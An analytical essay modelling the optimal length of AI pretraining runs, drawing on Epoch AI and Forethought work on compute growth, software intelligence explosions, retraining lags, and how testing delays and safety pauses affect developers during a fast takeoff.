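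None of these models is at the frontier, and smaller budgets may mean shorter runs. For the largest models, most of the evidence is reports and statements by executives. Elon Musk said in April 2026 that pretraining a 10-trillion-parameter model at xAI would take about two months. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* describes pretraining at the leading laboratories only as a "multi-month run". OpenAI's announcement to its staff about Spud gave an end date for pretraining but no start date.

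The trend towards longer runs has therefore probably not held. If it had, frontier runs would now last about seven months, but the available figures for the largest models are closer to two. The evidence is thin, and one well-documented six-month run at a leading laboratory would considerably weaken this conclusion. If runs leveled off at two months in 2025 and later began to lengthen again at 1.4x a year, they would not reach the 8.6-month limit until about 2030.

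In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI attributes the possible levelling-off to the wait calculation itself. This cannot be the whole explanation, because by the same formula a two-month run achieves only half of the best possible effective compute by its deadline, and a third month would raise this to two thirds. A developer who cared only about effective compute would extend the run. The pressure to release early and the value of the chips for other work seem better explanations. A reader of Sevilla and colleagues' forum copy suggested two more: researchers have not settled on the best model designs, and they want to publish quickly.

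### Compute growth without longer runs

Emberson and Edelman estimate that longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so they expect compute to grow more slowly once runs stop getting longer. The share seems to have been smaller since 2020, at about a fifth of the 5x yearly growth (on a logarithmic scale).

If run lengths stayed constant and nothing else changed, compute would grow by 3.6x a year instead of 5x. After three years, the largest run would use 47 times the starting compute instead of 125 times, a 2.7-fold difference. Developers could make up for this by adding chips faster, either by building clusters more quickly or by splitting a run among several sites.

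More chips seem able to replace much of the lost growth, but perhaps not all of it. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports that the computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3x a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5x a year. A run that used the whole of the largest data centre for a constant time would therefore grow by about 3.3x a year, which is close to 3.6x but short of 5x.

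For a few years, frontier runs can grow faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity while it operates, and that this capacity grows 2.3x a year. If the compute used per run grew 5x a year and run length stayed constant, a single run would need all of that capacity within five years. Epoch AI nevertheless expected training compute to keep growing 4x to 5x a year until 2030, mainly from additional chips.

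Epoch AI was less optimistic in its newsletter on delays. It estimated that every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and releasing the model. It thought laboratories could keep increasing training compute by 5x a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, but expected growth to slow after that.

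A slower supply of chips would make longer runs more attractive. Extending a run from two months to 8.6 months gives a developer 4.3 times as much training compute from the same cluster, equal to about eleven months of growth at 5x a year. If the release date is fixed, the run has to start earlier with older algorithms, so effective compute only doubles. Longer runs could therefore replace at most about one year of compute growth, and only once.

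### A cluster that is always busy

A laboratory that already owns a large cluster doesn't need to buy chips at the start of a run and has no single deadline. It has to decide how often to start a new run. None of the published estimates covers this case, so the derivation below is new.

Suppose the developer uses a cluster of constant size for one pretraining run after another, all of length L. Each run uses the best algorithms available when it starts, and each model serves customers until the next one is finished. Longer runs use more compute, but they leave customers using models with older algorithms, because each model takes longer to train and then stays in use for longer.

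A model's algorithms are L years old on its release and 2L years old when the next model replaces it. Over its time in service, their average age is 3L/2. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the developer should maximise the average of that logarithm. At time t it is

g_S × (t − 3L/2) + ln L + a constant.

Setting the derivative with respect to L to zero gives 1/L = 3g_S/2, and so

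L = 2/(3g_S).

For the busy developer, the best length is 7.3 months if algorithms improve 3x a year and 4.5 months if they improve 6x a year. For a single run with a fixed deadline and no progress in hardware, the best length at 3x would be 1/g_S, or 10.9 months. The busy developer's best length is one third shorter because each model has to remain useful until its successor is ready.

When a training run is longer or shorter than the best length, the formula from the basic model also gives the resulting reduction in average effective compute (a geometric average over time).

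| Run length | Share of the best, algorithms at 3x a year | Share of the best, algorithms at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33% | 49% |
| 2 months | 57% | 78% |
| 3 months | 74% | 93% |
| 4.5 months | 91% | 100% |
| 7.3 months | 100% | 87% |
| 12 months | 86% | 50% |

A fixed pause between runs or a fixed period of post-training before release does not change the best run length, because each makes every model's algorithms older by the same amount, however long the run. But dividing the cluster between two overlapping runs does change it. At 3x a year, each run should then last 8.7 months, with a release every 4.4 months, and the average effective compute is 40% lower than with one run at a time.

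Real clusters also grow. If the cluster grows at a continuous rate h, and new chips join the current run as they arrive, the same reasoning gives

L = −ln[1 − 2h / (3(g_S + h))] / h.

Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that OpenAI's stock of compute has been growing by about 2.2x a year. At that rate, the best length is 5.0 months if algorithms improve 3x a year and 3.5 months if they improve 6x. Growth in compute shortens the best length because a run that starts earlier uses a smaller cluster as well as older algorithms.

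In June 2026, Musk said that xAI planned to release new models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk Unveils Grok 4.5 Private Beta, Claims AI Rivals Claude Opus* (2026). If progress is 3x a year, a developer who used its whole cluster to train a new model each month would achieve only a third of the highest possible average effective compute. Monthly releases could still make sense if the models differ in size and purpose, or if each run teaches the developer something that improves the next. Musk was also describing a plan, so his statement doesn't show that xAI completed these runs.

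Other laboratories seem to keep a pretrained model for longer. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tested models on dated events from Wikipedia to find where their knowledge ends. The results suggest that Anthropic's models from Opus 4.7 onwards share one pretraining run with data up to late December 2025, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 has a different base from GPT-5.5. This inference assumes that pretraining ends soon after the date of its latest data. If the inference is correct, several product releases can come from one run, and the time in service in the formula should run from one pretrained model to the next.

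Most developers also use their clusters for more than pretraining. *AI in 2030* estimates that 60% to 80% of large developers' compute has gone to running models for users, and the rest has to cover experiments as well as training. When other teams can use any chips that a training run leaves free, a developer that owns its chips is in much the same position as one that rents them, and should use more chips for a shorter run. This may be the main reason frontier runs last about two months rather than seven or eight.

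## How faster progress would shorten the best run length

At today's pace of progress, the limit on run length is 8.6 to 12 months. This hardly restricts frontier developers, whose runs seem to last about two months. The limit could restrict them more if AI systems take over improving algorithms, because faster progress lowers it.

The extreme case is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware because AI systems improve AI algorithms. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine it in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). By software they mean everything except hardware, including training methods, network designs, data, and the tools a model uses. They hold hardware constant to see what software could do alone, though they expect developers would keep adding chips.

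### A faster but steady pace

If hardware does not improve, the best run length is 1/g_S, or 1.44 times the software doubling time. If software improves 3x a year, that is 10.9 months. The best run would last 44 days if software doubled every month, and 10 days if it doubled every week. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation of AI research might cut the doubling time to a month or two at first. They think software might soon double every few days in an explosion.

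The table shows how developers who keep a fixed run length fare as progress gets faster. The last two columns compare their effective compute with that of the best run ending on the same day.

| Software doubling time | Pace, 3x a year = 1 | Best run length | Two-month run | 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 months | 1 | 10.9 months | 41% | 61% |
| 3.8 months | 2 | 5.5 months | 69% | 90% |
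| 1 month | 7.6 | 44 days | 94% | 63% |
| 2 weeks | 16 | 20 days | 40% | 10% |
| 1 week | 33 | 10 days | 4% | 0.1% |

A 100-day training run is too short today, but it would be too long if algorithmic efficiency doubled every month. The best run would then last about 44 days. A 100-day run ending on the same date would start 56 days earlier, and the best run would use algorithms 3.6 times as efficient. The 100-day run would train for only 2.3 times as long, so it would end with 63% of the best run's effective compute. If efficiency doubled every week, the best run would last about 10 days and use algorithms more than 7,000 times as efficient as the 100-day run's. The 100-day run would then end with less than 1% of the best run's effective compute.

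The best run length falls to two months only when software efficiency doubles every six weeks, which is 5.5 times as fast as tripling every year. Until then, faster progress gives a developer that already trains for two months no reason to shorten its runs.

### When progress accelerates

Whether the pace would keep rising after automation depends on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips do more research, but each further improvement is harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers.

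Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress gradually slows. Now suppose each doubling takes only 50% more papers than the last. The first takes two months, the second takes a month and a half, and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before. These intervals add up to eight months, so in this toy model an infinite number of doublings would happen within that time.

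Eth and Davidson summarise the balance in one number, r, which is how many times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it, so when r is 1 they all take the same time. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 3, the next ones take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even with that slowdown, the five doublings would improve software about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

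### Run lengths in an accelerating world

The following derivation combines this growth model with the wait calculation and does not come from either source. Let R be cumulative research and A the efficiency of algorithms. By the definition of r, A is proportional to R^r. If AI systems do all the research on fixed hardware, the speed of research is proportional to A, so

dR/dt = c × R^r,

where c is a constant. For r above 1, the solution is

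R ∝ (t* − t)^(−1/(r − 1)), and therefore A ∝ (t* − t)^(−N), with N = r / (r − 1).

Here t* is the date at which A becomes infinite in the model. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the model must fail before then, but t* is still a useful reference point. The growth rate of A is N / (t* − t), which doubles whenever the time left until t* halves. Over the same period, A grows by a factor of 2^N, so N is the number of software doublings it takes to double the pace of progress.

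A developer with a deadline T chooses the start S that gives the most effective compute,

E(S) ∝ (t* − S)^(−N) × (T − S).

The derivative is zero when N × (T − S) = t* − S, so the best run length is

L = (t* − S) / N.

The best run therefore lasts 1/N of the time between its start and t*. When it ends, a fraction 1 − 1/N = 1/r of that time remains, so each run should be 1/r times as long as the one before.

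For example, if N = 5 (which corresponds to r = 1.25) and software is doubling every month when the first run starts, its growth rate is 0.693 a month, so t* is 5 / 0.693 = 7.2 months away.

| Run | Time left to t* at the start | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.21 months | 1.44 months |
| Second | 5.77 months | 1.15 months |
| Third | 4.62 months | 0.92 months |
| Tenth | 0.97 months | 0.19 months, or 6 days |

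Each run starts with algorithms about three times as efficient as those of the previous run and lasts 80% as long, so its effective compute is 2.4 times as large. By the end of the tenth run, less than six and a half months after the start, algorithms would be 70,000 times as efficient.

The formula also applies to a fizzle, in which progress slows down. With r = 0.7, each run should be 43% longer than the last, so a developer whose first run lasted 1.44 months should make the next two 2.06 and 2.94 months long. Very short runs could therefore be temporary, even if automation causes a large jump in the pace of research.

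This model assumes that a better algorithm makes every AI researcher more productive on the day someone finds it, before any new model is trained. That may be true of methods that let an existing model run with less compute, but not of methods that require a new model. Run lengths behave differently when progress depends on retraining.

The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers make twice as much progress. Davidson and Thomas Houlden drop this assumption in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They expect researchers working in parallel to duplicate some of each other's work, and they count labour as only half of what drives software progress, with compute for experiments as the other half. Their central estimate is that doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by a factor of 2^0.3, or 23%. With this exponent,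 which they call p, the formula becomes

N = r / (p × (r − 1)).

For r = 1.25, N rises from 5 to 17, and each run should be only 6% shorter than the last. The tenth run would last 25 days instead of 6.

### Why developers would want to finish earlier

Long training runs are an obstacle to an intelligence explosion, because if every generation of AI takes months to train, progress might be slow however good the researchers are. Eth and Davidson reply that developers choose how long a run lasts by weighing the value of finishing early against the price of computing power and how they expect that price to change. When progress is very fast, a model becomes outdated soon after release, so developers would put much more weight on finishing early.

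Developers can also use more efficient algorithms to save time. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient after a two-month run, the developer could make the next run a third as long and still use ten times as much effective compute. If every run is somewhat shorter than the last, run lengths could eventually approach zero.

The wait calculation shows how to divide such a gain between shorter runs and more effective compute. If progress is fast but steady, the developer should not shorten runs at all, because the best length depends on how quickly algorithms are improving and not on how good they already are. If progress accelerates, the developer should shorten the run by a factor equal to the Nth root of the gain and use the rest to increase effective compute. In the example with N = 5, a threefold gain allows a run 1.25 times shorter with 2.4 times the effective compute. Eth and Davidson's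 division of the 30-fold gain would be right for N of about 3, or r of about 1.5. They chose those numbers only as an illustration, but the division is consistent with their estimates of r.

Training and research would also need the same chips. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computing power needed to train a frontier model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Once those copies can do AI research, each extra week of training takes up chips that could have run a week of that research, which is another reason to keep runs short.

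### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI systems automate research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Epoch AI did this for several fields. For computer vision, it measured effort by the number of researchers. Eth and Davidson collected the results and added a rough estimate for algorithms in general. The last column of the table uses the simple model, without the correction for researchers working in parallel.

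| Field | Central estimate of r | Next run as a share of the last |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 125% |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 91% |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 71% |
| Data efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 63% |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 29% |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 | 25% |

Eth and Davidson rely most on the estimate for computer vision, where the 90% range for r is 0.8 to 2.4. They also mention a preliminary internal analysis in which Epoch AI found r to be at least as high for language models. The weakest figure, for algorithms in general, comes from comparing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the United States.

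They then raise their estimate to between 1 and 4, because these studies leave out most gains from post-training and from new capabilities. But all the data come from periods when researchers' computing power grew every year. This let them run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress credited to researchers in these estimates may have come from chips. In an explosion on fixed hardware, that source of progress would stop growing.

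Eth and Davidson offer several replies. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments of a given size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could check experiments for mistakes, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little compute, such as better prompting. Even so, Eth and Davidson lower their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves it unclear whether progress would accelerate at all.

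Davidson and Houlden make the adjustments one at a time, starting from the computer vision estimate:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable researchers | 2.8 |
| Post-training improves as well | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stays fixed | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

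The two adjustments for fixed hardware cut r by more than half. For the larger adjustment, Davidson and Houlden compare two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI estimated that efficiency doubled every nine months over a period when hardware was growing. Hernandez and Brown held the target accuracy fixed and found a doubling time of 16 months. Davidson and Houlden multiply r by 9/16 to exclude methods that researchers could discover only because they had larger machines. This is a reasonable use of the data, but the data cover only one task in one field.

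Their final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. They also expect r to fall as software approaches its limits, which they place 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first systems that fully automate AI research. In their model r falls steadily, so if it starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 a sixth of the way to those limits. After that, progress slows and the best run length rises again.

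The limits on experiments may also be stricter than this model allows. Davidson and Houlden assume that extra labour can partly make up for a lack of compute, however scarce compute becomes relative to labour. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, reviews the evidence for this. Two of them tried to measure how well labour can replace experimental compute, but their results were inconclusive. The paper also cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute for final training runs in 2024 and the rest for experiments. If experiments need that much compute, adding millions of AI researchers to the same chips might achieve little.

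The economists also give an extreme example of algorithms that work only at large scale. Capability in this example equals min(A, T) × T, where T now stands for training compute, so better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. Beyond that point, capability is T², and further research adds nothing until the developer uses more training compute. On fixed hardware, only a longer run provides more compute. A developer in this position should therefore start at once and train for longer, the opposite of what Eth and Davidson expect.

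### The size of the first jump

On Davidson and Houlden's central estimates, the sudden increase in pace when full automation arrives shortens the best run more than the acceleration afterward. With r starting at 1.2 and falling as described, their equations imply that the pace would peak less than 50% above its level just after automation. The initial jump is much larger, with a median estimate of a factor of 8 and a range of 2 to 32. If software has been improving at 3x a year, a factor of 8 shortens the best run from 10.9 months to about six weeks. A factor of 2 would shorten it to 5.5 months, and a factor of 32 to 10 days.

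Davidson and Houlden estimate the jump by imagining that each human researcher is replaced with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. Five AI researchers considering this scenario expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of 5. Davidson and Houlden translate that average into a tenfold speed-up in software progress. Their own economic model gives a factor of 15, and other methods give higher figures. They settled on 8 partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by then.

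Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten. They assume that software has contributed half of recent progress, so on fixed hardware, software would have to improve at 6 times its recent pace to produce three years of progress in one year, and at 20 times to produce ten. If training efficiency sped up by the same factors, the best run would last 1.8 months in the first case and 17 days in the second. They describe their model as a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and put little faith in the exact numbers.

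Their definition of software also differs from the one needed for the wait calculation. They measure software by how much research the AI systems can do, and they count one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software. If software in their sense doubled every month through better training alone, training efficiency would double every two months, and the best run would last 2.9 months instead of 44 days. If some of the software gains came from post-training instead, the best run would be even longer, because developers can add most of those gains to a finished model.

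### Evidence from 2026

AI systems now do a large part of the work at leading laboratories. Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces an index of how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

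*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude models rated the level of automation. Using a company's own models to judge their contribution is a weakness, but that alone would not explain such a steep rise.

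The index also does not measure speed. Suppose 26% of the work takes 26% of the working time, and Claude does it instantly. If everything else takes as long as before, the work as a whole would be only 1.35 times as fast. In practice Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but other steps can still cause delays. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

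OpenAI's researchers have also come to rely on AI agents. A company chart described by Willison (2026) shows that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to roughly $600 in late August. Most of the increase came after late July, when Willison guesses that employees had just gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. Like Anthropic's index, the chart measures how much researchers use AI, not how much faster algorithms improve.

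When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, it concluded that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. It also judged that Opus 5 had not crossed its threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

Cunningham and the other economists tried to calculate how close AI development is to accelerating by itself, without more people or chips. In their model, this happens when the product of three numbers exceeds 1:

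- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. They estimate that both have tripled each year, which gives a value of 1. This number plays the same role as r, but research effort here includes compute for experiments as well as labour.
- The response of capabilities to algorithms is about 6.5. It means that efficiency has to grow by about 17% to raise Epoch AI's capabilities index by one point.
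- The response of research to capabilities is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. No one has measured it directly.

Given the first two values, the third must exceed 1 / 6.5, or about 15% per point. The economists estimated the third value from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen by 16 points since February 2025, when estimates of the benefit from AI were not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 / 16, or about 9% per point. By this estimate, the feedback is a little over half as strong as it needs to be.

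The economists think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4% per point. But the return may have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the return would be 17% per point, which is above the threshold. The economists agree that the return has probably been increasing, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a note on an earlier version of the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and reports that the paper's two METR co-authors cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

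An acceleration could also be brief. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot can make a real contribution while picking only the low-hanging fruit. The economists' paper gives a similar example from the low-level code that runs on the chips. If that code already achieves half the possible speed, even perfect AI engineers can only double its speed.

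Some expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model cheaper to run or getting better answers from it. New network designs are harder to judge. The first large gains from automated research may therefore come mostly from work done after pretraining, which would give developers little reason to shorten the pretraining run.

Even a general speed-up of the reported size would shorten the best run only moderately. If researchers really produced four times as much, Davidson and Houlden's exponent of 0.3 implies that algorithms would improve 1.5 times as fast. With hardware still improving at 1.35x a year and algorithms at 3x a year before the speed-up, the best run would shorten from 8.6 to 6.1 months. If algorithms improved twice as fast, it would shorten to 4.8 months, still more than twice as long as frontier runs seem to last.

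## What retraining and fixed delays do to a takeoff

A takeoff is the period in which AI systems go from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing them. Its speed depends partly on how soon the AI researchers benefit from their own discoveries. Some improvements help them immediately, but others work only in a newly trained model. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* estimates that training a new frontier model takes about three months. It describes this as the main lag in the feedback loop in which AI improves AI software, and argues that such lags make an extremely sudden takeoff unlikely.

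Tom Davidson concludes in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that retraining would slow the acceleration but not prevent it. Acceleration takes about 20% longer in one of his two models and about three times as long in the other. He describes the work as a rough research note.

### The sixth doubling

In Davidson's theoretical analysis of AI progress, AI researchers improve the software, and then the developer trains a new model with it. He estimates that without this retraining, the number of software doublings needed to double the pace of progress, N, is about 5, though it could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.

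When progress requires both research and training, it is twice as fast overall only if each step takes half as long. Five doublings of software halve the research time. A sixth lets the developer train an equally capable model with half the compute, and so in half the time. N therefore rises from 5 to 6. If software is doubling every month when the acceleration begins, the date t* at which the growth model reaches infinity is 8.7 months away instead of 7.2.

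Retraining matters more when progress would otherwise accelerate very quickly. If N is 1, the extra doubling raises it to 2, and the acceleration takes twice as long.

We can see from the wait calculation why a developer would give up the sixth doubling. The best run length is 1/g, so it halves whenever the pace doubles. A developer who kept the original best length would get 74% of the best possible effective compute after the pace doubled once, and only 20% after it doubled twice.

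One extra doubling is not quite enough, however, because finding it uses up some of the easier ideas. The following correction uses the growth model from Davidson and Houlden's later paper for Forethought. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, g its growth rate and E the effective compute of the latest model. More capable models speed up research, but research gets harder as algorithms improve:

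g ∝ E^p / A^b.

The exponent p is about 0.3 in their central estimate, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Without retraining, E grows in step with A, so g ∝ A^(p − b), and the pace doubles after N = 1/(p − b) doublings of software. With retraining on fixed chips, E is proportional to A × L, and the best L is proportional to 1/g. Replacing E with A/g gives

g^(1 + p) ∝ A^(p − b),

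so the number of doublings rises from N to (1 + p) × N. For p = 0.3, it rises from 5 to 6.5, and the acceleration takes 30% longer instead of 20%. Davidson's answer of N + 1 is exact only if ideas never get harder to find.

The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in N. Davidson and Houlden used N + 1 in their simulations and found almost no change in the results. The probability of more than three years of AI progress within one year was 57% with retraining and 56% without it. For more than ten years of progress, it was 19% with retraining and 17% without.

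Retraining did not lower these probabilities, partly because Davidson and Houlden had already allowed for training time when they estimated the initial jump in pace, which produces much of the progress in their simulations. Retraining also makes a slowdown less severe, because developers can lengthen their runs as progress slows and so get more effective compute from the same chips. Progress eventually slows in all their simulations, so this effect partly offsets the weaker acceleration. The one- or two-point increases could also be sampling noise.

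### If automation comes suddenly

Davidson's other model, a pair of spreadsheets, starts when a developer has just finished a 100-day, 10²⁹ FLOP training run that produced the first AI able to fully automate AI research. At that point, algorithmic efficiency is doubling about every month, which Davidson considers roughly ten times today's pace.

In the spreadsheet without retraining, all the chips search for better algorithms, and each discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the spreadsheet with retraining, half the chips do research and half continue training the model. The researchers become more productive only as the model's total effective compute grows.

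This total grows slowly at first because the model already has 100 days of training behind it. After 60 days, algorithms are four times as efficient, but effective compute has risen only from 1.0 to 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. It reaches 2.5 × 10²⁹ after 100 days and 1.3 × 10³⁰ after 200. (Davidson's text describes the gain by day 200 as a hundredfold, but the figures in his table give thirteenfold.)

The next table shows how long the model takes to reach infinite capability, a figure that is useful mainly for comparison.

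| N | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

The rows also differ in the initial pace of research. If the AI researchers did not become more productive, software would take 1.4 months to double in the first row and half a month in the last.

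At N = 3, retraining lengthens the takeoff from 5 months to 16. If the first run lasts 30 days instead of 100, the takeoff lasts 10 months. Davidson concludes that a takeoff of less than 10 months is unlikely unless training runs are already shorter when AI automates research. Large gains that need no retraining, such as better post-training or more efficient ways to run the model, could also allow a takeoff that fast.

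The two models give such different answers mainly because they start with different run lengths. In the theoretical analysis, developers shorten their runs as progress gets faster, so a tenfold increase in pace would already have reduced a 100-day run to 10 days. In the spreadsheets, automation arrives before developers have shortened their runs. The way chips are divided also contributes to the difference, because only half of them are used for research in the version with retraining.

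According to the wait calculation, neither 30 nor 100 days is quite the right starting length. If automation came gradually, developers would probably have shortened their runs from about two months to the best length of 44 days, or somewhat less, by the time software doubled monthly, so the 30-day column would be a better guide than the 100-day one. If automation came suddenly, the first run might last about two months, which suggests a takeoff of 10 to 16 months at N = 3.

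The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads has risen over several months, which favours the gradual case. A developer that sees its algorithms improving faster each quarter can plan shorter runs before automation is complete.

### Training each model from scratch

Davidson's spreadsheet lets the developer keep improving the same model, so the original 100 days of training never lose their value. According to a Forethought note, Ege Erdil made a version in which the developer must train each new model from scratch. The note doesn't report his results, but Davidson's figures show why starting again could take much longer.

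If the developer immediately starts a new run on half the chips, with the algorithms available on the first day, the run needs 200 days to match the original model. If the developer waits 60 days, algorithms are four times as efficient and the same training takes 50 days, so the new model catches up on day 110. Waiting is better, but the original model has to do all the research for almost four months. Algorithms might also improve more slowly than in the spreadsheet, where continued training makes the researchers more productive during those 60 days.

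The developer could avoid some of this delay by moving more chips from research to training, or by continuing to train the old model while preparing a new one. A strict requirement to retrain from scratch would still probably make the takeoff longer than in Davidson's table, especially just after automation, when a short new run can't yet match the old model's effective compute.

Erdil is more sceptical about software-driven takeoffs in general. Davidson and Houlden cite a 2025 essay in which Erdil and Barnett doubt that such a takeoff could last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden's model predicts at least several further factors of ten.

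### A fixed delay between training and release

So far, the only delay has been training, which the developer can shorten. Other steps may take the same time however fast algorithms improve. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on date T and needs a fixed time d after training for tests and other preparations. A run of length L must start at T − d − L, so the model's effective compute is proportional to

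e^(g × (T − d − L)) × L.

The delay only multiplies this expression by e^(−gd), which doesn't depend on L, so the best run length is still 1/g. But the model will have e^(gd) times less effective compute on its release date, because its algorithms are older.

The table gives this factor when hardware is fixed.

| Pace of software | Two-week delay | One-month delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
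| 3x a year | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| Doubles every month | 1.4 | 2 | 8 |
| Doubles every two weeks | 2 | 4.5 | 92 |
| Doubles every week | 4 | 20 | 8,500 |

If software improves 3x a year, a developer that tests a model for three months before release could match a rival that releases immediately by training on about a third more chips. If software doubled every month, the developer would need eight times as many chips. A testing period that is a small disadvantage today could therefore become a serious one during a takeoff. If every developer had to wait three months, none would gain an advantage by skipping the tests, although all their models would be three months out of date at release.

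The delay slows the takeoff only if it comes before the developer starts using the AI for research. A developer might use a new model internally on the day training ends and spend the next three months testing it for public release. Customers would then have an outdated model while research inside the company continued at full speed.

### Testing, safety cases and pauses

AI systems could do some of the testing much faster than people, by writing test questions, running them on many copies of a model and checking the answers. Other work depends on human time. Outside experts may need weeks to look for dangerous behaviour, and regulators or company boards may want to read a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Davidson and Houlden exclude such delays from their scenario, assuming no pauses to help people understand what has changed, to make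 development safe or to assess legal risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training for safety reasons in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in part of the company's reinforcement learning and a delay of its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic reported pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. In September, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards.

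How much a pause sets a developer back depends on when it happens. A pause before a run takes time but lets the developer start with better algorithms. A pause during a run means the model is finished later with the same algorithms, apart from any improvements the developer can add partway through. A two-week pause during a run therefore has the same effect as a two-week delay before release.

When progress is fast, a pause can make it better to start a new run than to finish the old one. Suppose software efficiency doubles every month and a developer pauses for two weeks halfway through a 44-day run. When training resumes, the latest algorithms are 2.3 times as efficient as those the run started with. A new run using them for the remaining 22 days would get slightly more effective compute than the old run would get over all 44 days. Without the pause, finishing the old run would have been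 better. At today's rate of software progress, 3x a year, restarting a two-month run after the same pause would give only 57% as much effective compute as finishing it.

This assumes that research continues during the pause. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI's September pause also covered tool use by its most capable models, which presumably stopped some of the models' research work. If the AI systems doing research stop too, algorithms improve more slowly and the interrupted run loses less of its value. But a pause at one company doesn't stop its rivals, and the company can later adopt whatever they publish.

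### Runs that cannot get shorter

Training time may have a minimum. In reinforcement learning, each round of training has to wait for the model to finish its attempts so they can be graded. If each attempt takes a day and training needs 30 rounds in sequence, this stage lasts at least 30 days, even with unlimited chips to run attempts in parallel.

In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke considers a similar argument, that training should take longer as models learn longer tasks. He gives several reasons why this has not visibly slowed progress. Developers may have fixed serious bugs that wasted most of their compute. Models may also have become more useful through traits such as persistence, which developers can improve without much extra compute. And people find it hard to judge progress in systems about as intelligent as themselves. He therefore doubts that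 we can infer much about the pace of AI progress from a general rule about longer tasks.

His reasons explain how models could keep improving despite longer tasks, but each attempt would still take time. Faster chips and more efficient models would shorten tasks that consist mainly of thinking or writing code. They would help less with tasks that involve waiting for a laboratory experiment or a customer's reply.

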